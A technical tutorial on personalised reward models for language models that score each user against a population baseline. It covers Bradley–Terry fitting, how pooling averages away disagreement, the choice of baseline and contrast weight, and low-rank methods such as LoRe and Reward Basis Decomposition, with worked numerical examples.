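# Contrastive reward models for personal preferences: scoring a user against a population baseline

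## How reward models average over people

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how much people would prefer that response. Chatbot developers use these scores to train the language models that write the responses, and sometimes to pick the best of several drafts. Most reward models return the same score for every user. A contrastive reward model for personal preferences uses that shared score as a population baseline and adds a correction for how one user differs from it. The correction is needed because developers build the shared score from many people's judgements.

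### From choices to scores

Reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Grades on a scale would provide more information because they also record how strong a preference is. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected grades partly for that reason in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, but they concede that grading takes more thought, which adds noise, and that a 70 from one person may not mean the same as a 70 from another.

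To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. With a gap of 0, people choose each response half the time. With a gap of 1, they choose the first response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2.20, 90% of the time. If people choose the first response with probability p, the gap is log(p / (1 − p)).

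The reward model itself is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the loss

L(r) = −average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over all comparisons in the dataset. If the network puts the chosen response 2.20 ahead, the comparison adds 0.11 to the sum behind that average. If it puts the chosen response 2.20 behind, the comparison adds 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore cost a great deal, and the network does best by matching its gaps to the frequencies in the data.

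Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the scores to work. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, lay out the usual three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples, which gives a reference model π_ref. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model. Finally they train a new version of the language model, π, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

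The first term is the average reward of the responses that π generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π puts more probability on text that the reference model would rarely produce. The penalty is useful because a reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data, and without a penalty the language model tends to produce odd text that scores well. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

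This objective has an exact solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, inverts this relation and fits the language model directly to the comparisons, using β log(π / π_ref) in place of the reward. DPO has no separate reward model, but it uses the same loss and treats disagreement between people in the same way.

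### What pooling does to disagreement

The loss has no variable for the person who made the choice. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare this to assuming a single user whose preferences are the average of everyone's.

If 70 of 100 users choose a short answer over a long one with probability 0.9, and the other 30 choose it with probability 0.1, the individual reward gaps are large, at +2.20 for the 70 and −2.20 for the 30. The pooled probability of choosing the short answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.66 / 0.34), by coincidence also about 0.66. That gap represents a mild preference for the short answer, which none of the 100 users has.

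A hundred people who really had that mild taste would produce the same pooled frequencies as the divided population. Their average reward gap would be 0.66, whereas the divided population's is 0.7 × 2.20 − 0.3 × 2.20 = 0.88. Without a record of who chose what, no amount of such data can distinguish the two cases. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that anonymous comparisons cannot identify the average reward across types of user.

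Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, state the effect of pooling as a lemma. Suppose n people compare the same two responses to the same prompt, and k of them choose the first. If nothing restricts the form of the reward function, the fitted reward satisfies

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) = k / n.

To prove this, let s be the reward gap. The loss on these comparisons is −k log σ(s) − (n − k) log(1 − σ(s)), and its slope is zero exactly where σ(s) = k / n. Li and colleagues call this majority voting, though strictly the reward model stores the vote share and the language model turns it into a majority decision. In the example, if the reference model writes short and long answers equally often, the trained model favors short ones by a factor of exp(0.66 / β). This is about 2 to 1 with β = 1, but about 760 to 1 with β = 0.1, so the thirty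 users who want long answers almost never get one.

A second lemma from the same paper concerns who bears the cost. The pooled probability is a weighted average, so its distance from the minority's true probability equals the majority's share of the population times the difference between the groups. Its distance from the majority's equals the minority's share times that same difference. As the majority grows, the average slides towards it and away from everyone else. With the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 from the example:

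| Majority's share | Pooled probability of choosing the short answer | Pooled reward gap | Error for the majority | Error for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

Li and colleagues also tested this on a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. They replaced the annotators' real choices with a rule under which 70% of annotators always prefer the longer summary and 30% always prefer the shorter. They then trained a model with ordinary DPO on data from the ten most active annotators, seven who preferred longer summaries and three who preferred shorter ones. Held-out pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, was 74.8% for the majority and 25.1% for the minority, about half what random guessing would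 achieve. The two figures add up to about 100% because the groups follow opposite rules, so each ranking that is right for one is wrong for the other. Real people seldom disagree so completely, so the test is best read as the worst case.

A minority can lose out even when its tastes don't conflict with the majority's. Chakraborty and colleagues built two groups from a set of film reviews: a majority that wanted positive text and did not care about length, and a minority that wanted concise text and did not care about sentiment. A short, positive review would have suited both, but the model they trained on a single pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. Their theory also gives a lower bound on the mismatch between the pooled reward and a group's own reward. This bound rises as the group's share of the population falls, which is consistent with the second lemma.

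With three or more responses, a single set of Bradley–Terry scores may not fit the pooled choices. If the example also included a medium answer halfway between the other two, the seventy users would have a gap of 2.20 between short and medium and another 2.20 between medium and long, and the thirty would have the reverse. The pooled probability would be 0.66 for each neighbouring pair. Scores that fit those pairs would put a gap of 1.33 between short and long, which gives a probability of 0.79, but the true pooled probability is 0.70. The trained scores are therefore a compromise that depends on which pairs the annotators happened to see.

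Shirali and colleagues show that, given enough data, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. Here it is the probability that a random user prefers the response to a random alternative from the dataset. This ranking can go wrong in two ways that more data of the same kind would not fix. In one of their constructed cases, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly favour medium length. Average reward ranks medium last, but the Borda count ranks it first. In another case, raising the frequency of an irrelevant third response from 2% to 4% of the dataset reverses the order of the other two.

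Barreto and colleagues show that if 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other, a system that cannot tell the two groups apart must either disappoint 49% of people every time or disappoint everyone about half the time. In the example of short and long answers, always giving the short one matches a user's choice 66% of the time. Learning which group the user belongs to before choosing raises this to 90%. When everyone agrees, the gain is zero, and a model that tells users apart may need more data to reach the same accuracy. The gain therefore depends on how much real people disagree, which has to be measured.

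### Why not one model per person

The first obstacle to fitting a separate reward model to each user is the shortage of data per person. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, a standard training set, number about 169,000 from 115 annotators, and training pools them all. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median participant in PRISM, a dataset built with personalisation in mind, supplied 19 comparisons. Even if all 19 compared a short response with a long one, an estimate of that user's probability of preferring the shorter response could have a standard error of 11 percentage points. But they cover half a dozen conversations on different subjects, and a network with billions of weights could fit all 19 without learning anything that carries over to the next prompt.

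The second obstacle is storage and computing power. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so storing a separate model for each of a million users would take 16 petabytes. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023) reject fine-tuning for each user in *LaMP* because of the computing power needed for training and the capacity needed to store and serve the results. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) go further in *PersonalLLM* and call it impractical to store even an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model, for every user. Researchers disagree about adapters, which several of the methods that follow use, but they agree that a reward model has to learn mostly from people other than the user.

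### The datasets

This work repeatedly uses two collections of human comparisons. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. Each rating carries a pseudonymous user number and links to a survey of the person's background and wishes. Participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has only one annotator and the first lemma never applies exactly. The averaging happens inside the network, which applies what it learns from one person's choice to similar prompts from others. A pooled model also gains some indirect knowledge of its users from their prompts. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a model can learn the preferences associated with a type of question.

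Community Alignment, from Zhang and colleagues, is larger and has more comparisons per person, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries and a median of 67 each. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts, so it shows where people disagree about the same responses. Its candidate responses also differ more from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 language models, answering everyday prompts in English, expressed values matching only 41% of people's preferences. Choosing among near-identical answers reveals little about a person's preferences, so the researchers prompted one model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values.

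The two datasets make different trade-offs between the number of people and the number of comparisons per person. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is tightest when each rater contributes only one. If the number of raters is fixed instead, some error remains no matter how many comparisons each rater contributes. But a dataset with one comparison per rater would provide almost no information about any individual's taste.

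PersonalLLM replaces people with simulated users. Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 prompts with eight strong responses each, scored every response with ten existing reward models, and defined each user as a random set of weights on those ten scores. This method can generate any number of users whose true rewards are known, though Zollo and colleagues do not present them as accurate models of real people. It also favours any method that assumes a user's reward is a weighted mixture of a few shared scores, because the simulated users are defined that way.

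LaMP and LongLaMP test whether a model can use a person's past data to predict what that person did next, and they contain no comparisons. Salemi and colleagues built LaMP from three classification tasks, such as predicting the star rating a user gave a product, and four short writing tasks, such as composing a headline in a journalist's style. According to *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026), LaMP remains the standard testbed, with histories that average from about 16 tweets to more than 180 reviews per user. *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to emails, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. The target in the writing tasks is the text the user wrote, which is direct evidence of how they write but only indirect evidence of what they like to read.

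Both benchmarks score writing with ROUGE, a family of measures that *ROUGE* (2004) introduced for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the machine's text shares with the human's, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps. Suppose a user's headline was "Cheap flights to Lisbon this spring" and the model wrote "Cheap spring flights to Lisbon". Five of the user's six words appear, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.83, and four appear in order, for a ROUGE-L recall of 0.67. "Low fares for a Portuguese holiday" would score zero on both because it shares no words with the user's headline, even though the meaning is similar.

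Scores also depend heavily on the task. For new users, Salemi and colleagues report best ROUGE-1 scores of 0.19 on news headlines and 0.59 on email subjects, so comparisons across tasks mean little. ROUGE is weakest on long texts, where a good imitation of someone's style can share few exact words with the original. For that reason, *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) used LongLaMP's tasks but replaced ROUGE with a language model as the judge.

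## Choosing the baseline and the form of the contrast

A contrastive reward model writes the reward of user u as a sum:

r_u(x, y) = b(x, y) + δ_u(x, y)

Here b is the population baseline, a score that stands for what users in general prefer. The personal deviation δ_u is what remains of the user's reward after subtracting the baseline, and the sum of the two is the personal reward. To rank responses, developers can use a slightly more general score:

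s(x, y) = b(x, y) + λ · δ_u(x, y)

The contrast weight is λ. At λ = 0 the score does not depend on the user, at λ = 1 it equals the personal reward, and above 1 it exaggerates the user's differences from other people. Before using the formula, developers have to choose a baseline and a way to represent the deviation from it.

### Three forms of the deviation

One form splits each user's weights in two. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, start from a frozen reward model that turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, e(x, y). A matrix V, the same for all users, condenses that list into a few basis scores, and each user has a weight for every basis score. The weights are the sum of a population vector w̄ and a personal vector d_u, so

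r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀV(w̄ + d_u).

The baseline is e(x, y)ᵀVw̄ and the deviation is e(x, y)ᵀVd_u. Setting d_u to zero for everyone leaves an ordinary reward model, so it is easy to measure what the personal part contributes. The weights can be negative, so one user can reward what another penalises. An earlier method, LoRe, requires non-negative weights that add up to one, so with a single basis score it ranks responses identically for everyone. On simulated users with opposing tastes, LoRe with one basis score predicted 51% of held-out choices, and the version with signed weights predicted 89%.

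Another form subtracts an average over users. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that gives every product i in a catalogue a score r(u, i) for a given shopper u. The baseline is the product's average score m(i) over a fixed sample of 4,000 shopping histories, and the deviation is r(u, i) − m(i). Subtracting the average is meant to stop a recommender from offering everyone the same few products. This form needs no new reward model, but the existing scorer must already score products differently for different users.

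The log-ratio form compares two language models. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (Bu, Jung et al., 2025) uses a generic model π₀ and a personalised model π_u, which is the generic model plus an adapter tuned on one user's past writing. The reward for a response y to a prompt x is log(π_u(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). If the personalised model is twice as likely as the generic one to write a response, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The method uses no separate reward model, so it isn't obvious why this score counts as a reward.

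### Why a log-ratio is a reward

The justification comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and it starts from the penalised objective of RLHF, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. For a single prompt x, define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) and π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities in π\* add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

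r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimal model. The preceding line then expresses the reward in terms of two models and β log Z(x), which is infeasible to compute because Z(x) sums over every possible response. But this term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only these differences.

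To apply this to a user, suppose that developers trained the generic model π₀ on the baseline b and the personalised model π_u on b + δ_u, starting from the same reference model and using the same β. In the ratio of the two solutions, π_ref and b both drop out:

β log(π_u(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = δ_u(x, y) + a term that depends only on the prompt and the user.

The log-ratio is then the personal deviation. If the generic model is π_ref, with no preference training, the same calculation gives the whole personal reward.

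The previous section's example of short and long answers shows the difference. With β = 1 and a reference model that writes both equally often, a generic model trained on the pooled reward writes the short answer 66% of the time. A model trained for a user in the minority that prefers long answers writes the short answer 10% of the time. The log-ratio is log(0.10 / 0.66) = −1.89 for the short answer and log(0.90 / 0.34) = 0.97 for the long one. The gap between them, −2.86, is the user's gap of −2.20 minus the pooled gap of 0.66. Measured against the untrained reference model, the log-ratios are −1.61 and 0.59, with a gap of −2.20, the user's full preference.

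Personalised models seldom satisfy these conditions in practice. Bu and colleagues first tune theirs to imitate the user's writing, with no explicit reward and no KL penalty. They argue that the adapter has the same effect as the penalty, because it leaves the original weights frozen and so keeps the personalised model close to the generic one. The argument is plausible but loose, since a small adapter can still change some probabilities a great deal. Mathematically, a log-ratio always corresponds to some reward. Shirali and colleagues define a model's induced reward as the reward for which that model would be optimal, which equals the log-ratio multiplied by β. Whether this reward matches what the user wants has to be tested empirically.

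### What to measure the user against

The baseline is a choice, and the size of the deviation depends on it. For a minority user in the example, whose own gap between short and long answers is −2.20, four reasonable baselines give four different deviations:

| Baseline | Baseline gap | Minority user's deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One reward fitted to everyone's pooled choices | 0.66 | −2.86 |
| Mean of all users' individual rewards | 0.88 | −3.08 |
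| Mean reward of the user's own group | −2.20 | 0.00 |
| Untuned model with no preference about length | 0.00 | −2.20 |

The choice of baseline matters unless λ = 1 and the numbers are exact, in which case the subtracted baseline is added back. At λ = 0.25, the minority user's score gap is −0.05 with the pooled baseline and 0.11 with the mean, so the user gets a long answer with one baseline and a short answer with the other. The choice also matters when data are scarce, because a user with no estimated deviation gets the baseline score.

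Deviations from the mean cancel out over the population. Measured from the pooled fit, they average +0.22, so a little of what the population shares ends up in the personal part. Shirali and colleagues give a deeper argument for the mean. Choices reveal a user's rewards only up to an added constant, so a sensible way of combining users should give the same ranking whatever those constants are. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of users' rewards (plus a constant) meet this requirement. Ranking by the reward of the worst-off user does not, because adding a constant to one person's scores can change who counts as worst off. The mean's drawback is that it requires knowing who made each choice.

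Splitting the weights gives a baseline between the two. Adding an amount to w̄ and subtracting it from every d_u changes no prediction, so the comparisons alone cannot determine how to divide the weights between baseline and deviations. Eldagla and colleagues fix the division by penalizing the size of both the population reward and the deviations. At the best fit, the average deviation equals the baseline multiplied by the ratio of the first penalty to the second. With their tuned values of 0.01 and 10, that is a thousandth of the baseline, so the baseline is practically the mean of the fitted personal rewards. But the penalty on deviations also pulls those rewards together. In the example, with plenty of data, a very light penalty on deviations would put the baseline gap near 0.88, and one heavy enough to suppress all deviations would lower it to the pooled 0.66.

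A baseline drawn from similar users leaves less to learn about the individual. However, someone has to identify the group first, and the group's shared taste disappears from the deviation, as the zero in the table shows. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group baseline is the better starting point. They simulated 40 users in four equal groups, which differed in whether they wanted elementary or PhD-level answers and whether they wanted humour. They then tuned a personal reward model for every user from each of several starting points, including a model trained on the user's own group and a single model built by federated learning, in which each user trains a copy locally and a server averages the copies.

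Before personal tuning, the group models predicted 92.2% of choices and the shared model 50.4%, which is about chance. After ten steps of tuning on each user's own data, the shared model reached 93.45% and the group models 91.45%. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that the averaged shared model had learned which features distinguish the responses, while opposing preferences about those features cancelled out. Its typical reward gap was only about 2.4 in either direction, so a few steps could reverse it. A model trained in the ordinary way on all the data at once also started at chance, but its gaps were about 16, and ten steps raised its accuracy to only 52.15%.

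The two-point advantage over the group models is small, and real groups are rarely such exact opposites. Still, the experiment shows that accuracy before adaptation is a poor guide to which baseline will adapt well. The shared model's advantage also depends on the groups being balanced in size. When Kim and colleagues made two of the groups three times as large as the others, the preferences no longer fully cancelled out, so the shared model favoured the majority and adapted much more slowly.

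The baseline can instead be limited to users who engaged with similar items, so that a difference in subject isn't mistaken for a difference in taste. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) does this by subtracting those users' representations from the target user's.

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Makes You Unique*, compare a user with other people who reviewed the same product. They sort the reviewers into five clusters by their text and keep only the most central person from each of the four clusters that the user does not belong to. This is the reverse of a similar-group baseline because it compares the user with people who write differently. The choice is partly practical, since a language model describes the differences in words and comparing everyone with everyone would require too much computation.

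An untuned model is the easiest baseline to obtain, but a personalised model has been tuned to the task as well as to the user's taste. Bu and colleagues report ROUGE-1 scores for an untuned model, the same model tuned on other users' data, and that model tuned further on the individual. On news headlines the scores are 0.119, 0.200 and 0.203, so nearly all the improvement comes from learning to write headlines. A log-ratio against the untuned model would probably reward text for looking like a headline. On product reviews the scores are 0.287, 0.289 and 0.319, so almost all the improvement is personal. Because Bu and colleagues personalise a model already tuned on other users, that model can serve as the baseline and keep the task out of the contrast.

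### Why the deviation alone is not a preference

It is tempting to drop the baseline and choose whatever is most distinctive of the user. Suppose responses A, B and C have baselines of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0, and one user's deviations for them are 0.2, 1.0 and 1.5. The winner depends on the contrast weight:

| Score | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | A |
| λ = 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | −0.25 | A |
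| λ = 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | B |
| λ = 3 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | B |
| λ = 10 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 14.0 | C |
| Deviation alone | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | C |

The row for λ = 1 gives the user's actual rewards, and C's is the lowest. C has the largest deviation only because other people like it even less than this user does. A scores highest when λ is below 0.625, the value at which 2.0 + 0.2λ equals 1.5 + λ. C scores highest when λ is above 5, the value at which 1.5 + λ equals −1.0 + 1.5λ.

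The same mistake can enter through the training data. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers tuning a model with one user's past writing as good examples and other users' writing as bad examples. Other people's reviews are also clear, relevant and recognisable as reviews, so the model learns to avoid qualities that the user shares with everyone. Ma and colleagues call this preference overlap. Qiu and colleagues guard against a similar loss by giving the language model the user's past reviews along with the list of differences, because the differences alone miss part of what the user likes.

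If both parts of the score were exact, λ = 1 would be the right weight by definition. A smaller weight is a hedge against a deviation estimated from too few comparisons. A larger one makes sense if the personalised model has absorbed too little of the user's taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, make that second assumption about models that receive a written description of the user's preferences. They compute the probability of each response with and without the description and score it as

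(1 − λ) log π(y | without) + λ log π(y | with).

The score is the response's log-probability without the description plus λ times the log-ratio of its probabilities with and without the description. The baseline is therefore how likely the model is to write the response for anyone. With λ = 1, the score is the ordinary log-probability given the description. The default, λ = 20, gives 20 times the log-probability with the description minus 19 times the log-probability without it.

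That default can't be compared directly with the weights in the example, where any weight above 5 picks the worst response, because log-probabilities and reward scores have different scales. A high weight may also be less risky here, because the candidates are the model's own samples, 16 per prompt in the main tests, and probably include few responses as generally disliked as C. Even so, on two tests of whether responses respect a user's preferences, performance rose and then fell as λ increased, though the differences between weights of 3, 10, 20 and 50 were small compared with the method's lead over its competitors.

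Bu and colleagues write the score as log π_u − α log π₀. Apart from an overall scale, which does not affect rankings, this is the same score with λ = 1 / (1 − α), so α values of 0, 0.5 and 0.95 correspond to λ values of 1, 2 and 20. At α = 1, the score is just the deviation, log π_u − log π₀. To rule out many distinctive but implausible choices, they consider only next words whose probability under the personalised model is at least a set fraction of the most likely word's.

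A moderate contrast also worked best in recommender research. *Post-hoc Popularity Bias Correction in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2025) penalises global preference when estimating what an individual likes. The best penalty coefficient was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 depending on the dataset, so the contrast weight needs tuning on held-out data for each application.

### Subtractions that cannot change a ranking

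"Contrastive" has another meaning in this field. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare a response with other responses to the same prompt, without considering individual users. Before reinforcement learning begins, they generate up to five baseline responses per prompt and score them with the usual reward model. During training, they subtract the average baseline score from each new response's score.

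The amount subtracted is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cannot change their order. It also cannot change the exact solution of the penalised objective, because it lowers the value of every possible model by the same amount. Even so, on 100 prompts about harmlessness, evaluators preferred the method's responses to those of standard reinforcement learning 32% of the time, preferred the standard responses 15% of the time, and otherwise judged them tied. Any benefit from the subtraction must therefore come from the training process. Reinforcement learning estimates each update from a limited sample of responses, and subtracting a typical score for the prompt makes the estimates less noisy, which is one explanation Shen and colleagues offer. They also rescale the rewards, which changes the balance between reward and penalty and may account for some of the gain.

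Rafailov and colleagues prove the general rule that adding or subtracting any function of the prompt alone leaves both the choice probabilities and the optimal model unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the part about choice probabilities as a formal proposition. The amount added or subtracted can differ between users without changing any user's ranking. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) centres each user's scores on their average under a reference model, and *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) measures rewards against the past average of the user's preference group. Neither step changes which response scores highest for a given user, though the group average does affect how much weight each response gets in training.

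A subtraction can reorder responses only if its size varies from one response to another. Li, Dong and colleagues point out that removing a product's average over users causes such reordering, and dividing by a generic model's probability has the same effect. In the example with A, B and C, subtracting the baselines moves C from last place to first.

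## Fitting the shared part and the individual part from comparisons

To split a user's reward into a population baseline and a personal deviation, developers need comparisons that record who made each choice. Most methods then fit the two parts similarly, describing each response by its position along a few directions that all users share, and each user by a weight for each direction.

### Shared directions and personal weights

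*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea from collaborative ranking in recommender systems, where each of N users compares a few of M items and the task is to estimate every user's score for every item. These scores form a table with N rows and M columns. If tastes vary in only a few ways, the table is close to the product of two much smaller ones. One holds K weights for each user, and the other holds each item's scores on K shared scales. Each user then has K unknown numbers instead of M, so estimating their scores can take far fewer comparisons.

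For a language model, an item is a prompt with a response, and no table could list them all. LoRe, which is short for low-rank reward modelling, therefore replaces the table of item scores with a function. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run each prompt and response through the frozen reward model to get e(x, y), which here holds the 4,096 numbers that the model computes just before its final score.
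2. For each comparison, subtract the rejected response's list from the chosen one's to get Δ.
3. Set up the shared matrix V, whose K columns are the shared directions, and a list of K weights w_u for each user. The reward gap in a comparison is then ΔᵀVw_u.
4. Adjust V and all the users' weights together to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(ΔᵀVw_u).

For a new user, developers keep V fixed and repeat the last step to fit only that user's weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the same kind of linear combination.

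Only the first step needs much computing power, and developers run it once. Eldagla and colleagues, who use the same procedure, spent less than $15 on graphics processors for that step. Fitting eight directions and the weights of 200 users then took about three minutes on an ordinary processor. The fitted part is also small. With 1,000 users and ten directions, V contains 40,960 numbers and the users' weights another 10,000. Two earlier methods that Bose and colleagues use for comparison replace V with small neural networks and would need about 2.4 million numbers each.

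Because LoRe's weights are non-negative and add up to one, each user's reward function is a weighted average of K shared ones. Suppose there are two shared functions, and the first scores a short answer 1.2 higher than a long one while the second scores it 1.0 lower. For a user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.32, and the user chooses the short answer 58% of the time. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the gap is −0.56 and the user chooses it 36% of the time. The gap always stays between −1.0 and 1.2, so a handful of comparisons can't produce an extreme estimate.

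LoRe also averages the loss over each user's comparisons before summing across users, so that everyone has the same influence on V. A single comparison by someone who made 20 counts ten times as much as one by someone who made 200. This keeps a few very active annotators from dominating V, but it makes V more sensitive to noise from people who contributed little. A fault in LoRe's released code affected its published accuracy figures, so the design is a better guide to the method than the scores.

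### Separating the population from the person

LoRe's weights mix what a user shares with everyone and what is particular to that user. Developers can separate the two afterwards by averaging the weights over users and subtracting the average. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), the method of Eldagla and colleagues that splits each user's weights into w̄ + d_u, makes the separation part of the fit. It chooses V, the population weights w̄ and every user's d_u together to minimise

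−(1/|D|) Σ_u Σ_(Δ in D_u) log σ(ΔᵀV(w̄ + d_u)) + ρ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + ρ_dev (1/N) Σ_u ‖Vd_u‖².

Here D_u is the set of user u's comparisons, |D| is the number of comparisons from all users, and N is the number of users. The first term is the usual loss averaged over all comparisons, so people who contribute more data have more influence than in LoRe. The other two terms penalize the squared length of the population direction, Vw̄, and of each user's deviation, Vd_u. Developers set the penalty strengths, ρ_pop and ρ_dev, separately.

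The penalties apply to Vw̄ and Vd_u because a penalty on the weights alone could be reduced without changing any reward. For example, doubling V and halving all the weights would cut such a penalty to a quarter.

Eldagla and colleagues tuned the penalties and the learning rate in 33 runs, using held-out comparisons. Changing the random starting values moved accuracy by about three percentage points, while changing the penalties moved it by about a tenth of a point. They therefore started every run from the same values, to avoid choosing settings that scored well only because of their starting values. RBD recovered tastes they had planted in simulated data, but on PRISM and Community Alignment the deviations added almost nothing to accuracy.

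RBD's weights can be negative, so a single column v for brevity can represent both people who want short answers and people who want long ones. LoRe needs a second column, −v. With weights of w on v and 1 − w on −v, a user's direction is (2w − 1)v, which can lie anywhere between −v and v. On the simulated users with opposing tastes from the previous section, LoRe with two directions matched RBD with one, at about 89%.

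Signed weights save at most one direction, so they matter most when K is very small. K + 1 points can surround any finite set of points in K dimensions, just as a large enough triangle can surround any finite set of points on a page. LoRe with K + 1 reward functions can therefore represent every user that RBD can represent with K directions.

The individual directions are hard to interpret. Suppose that one fit has a column b for brevity and a column f for formality, and gives a user weights of 2 and −1. Another fit could have the columns b + f and b − f and give the same user weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The user's direction is identical, because

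0.5(b + f) + 1.5(b − f) = 2b − f.

More generally, multiplying V by any invertible K × K matrix R and all the weights by R⁻¹ leaves every reward and both penalties unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the two versions. The users' reward functions and the space spanned by V's columns are identifiable, but the individual columns are not, so the third direction, for example, has no meaning on its own. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only Vw̄ and each user's combined direction, V(w̄ + d_u).

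LoRe's constraint narrows the set of reward functions and weights that fit the comparisons equally well, but does not reduce it to one. With two reward functions, every user's reward function lies on the line between them. The two functions can be moved further apart along that line without changing any user's reward function, as long as the weights are adjusted to match.

### One user by hand

The penalty on deviations limits how far a few choices can move a user's estimated weights from the population's. For example, brevity might have a population weight of 0.85. When one answer is a unit shorter than another, the population model predicts that people will choose the shorter one σ(0.85) = 70% of the time. A new user makes eight comparisons between answers one unit apart and picks the longer answer in six. For this user, the shorter answer's reward minus the longer one's is 0.85 + δ, where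 δ is the personal deviation.

Without a penalty, the fitted probability equals the observed frequency. The user chose the shorter answer two times out of eight, so σ(0.85 + δ) = 0.25. This gives 0.85 + δ = log(0.25 / 0.75) = −1.10, and δ = −1.95.

With a penalty of δ²/2, the quantity to minimise is

−2 log σ(0.85 + δ) − 6 log(1 − σ(0.85 + δ)) + δ²/2.

Its slope is zero where

8σ(0.85 + δ) − 2 + δ = 0.

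The solution is δ ≈ −1.24. There, the model predicts 3.24 choices of the shorter answer out of eight, 1.24 more than the user made, and the pull of the penalty balances this difference. The user's total weight is −0.39, a mild preference for longer answers.

| Comparisons | Longer answer chosen | δ without penalty | δ with penalty | Total weight with penalty | Predicted share of longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
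| 0 | – | undetermined | 0.00 | 0.85 | 30% |
| 4 | 3 | −1.95 | −0.93 | −0.08 | 52% |
| 8 | 6 | −1.95 | −1.24 | −0.39 | 60% |
| 80 | 60 | −1.95 | −1.83 | −0.98 | 73% |
| 8 | 8 | −∞ | −1.97 | −1.12 | 75% |

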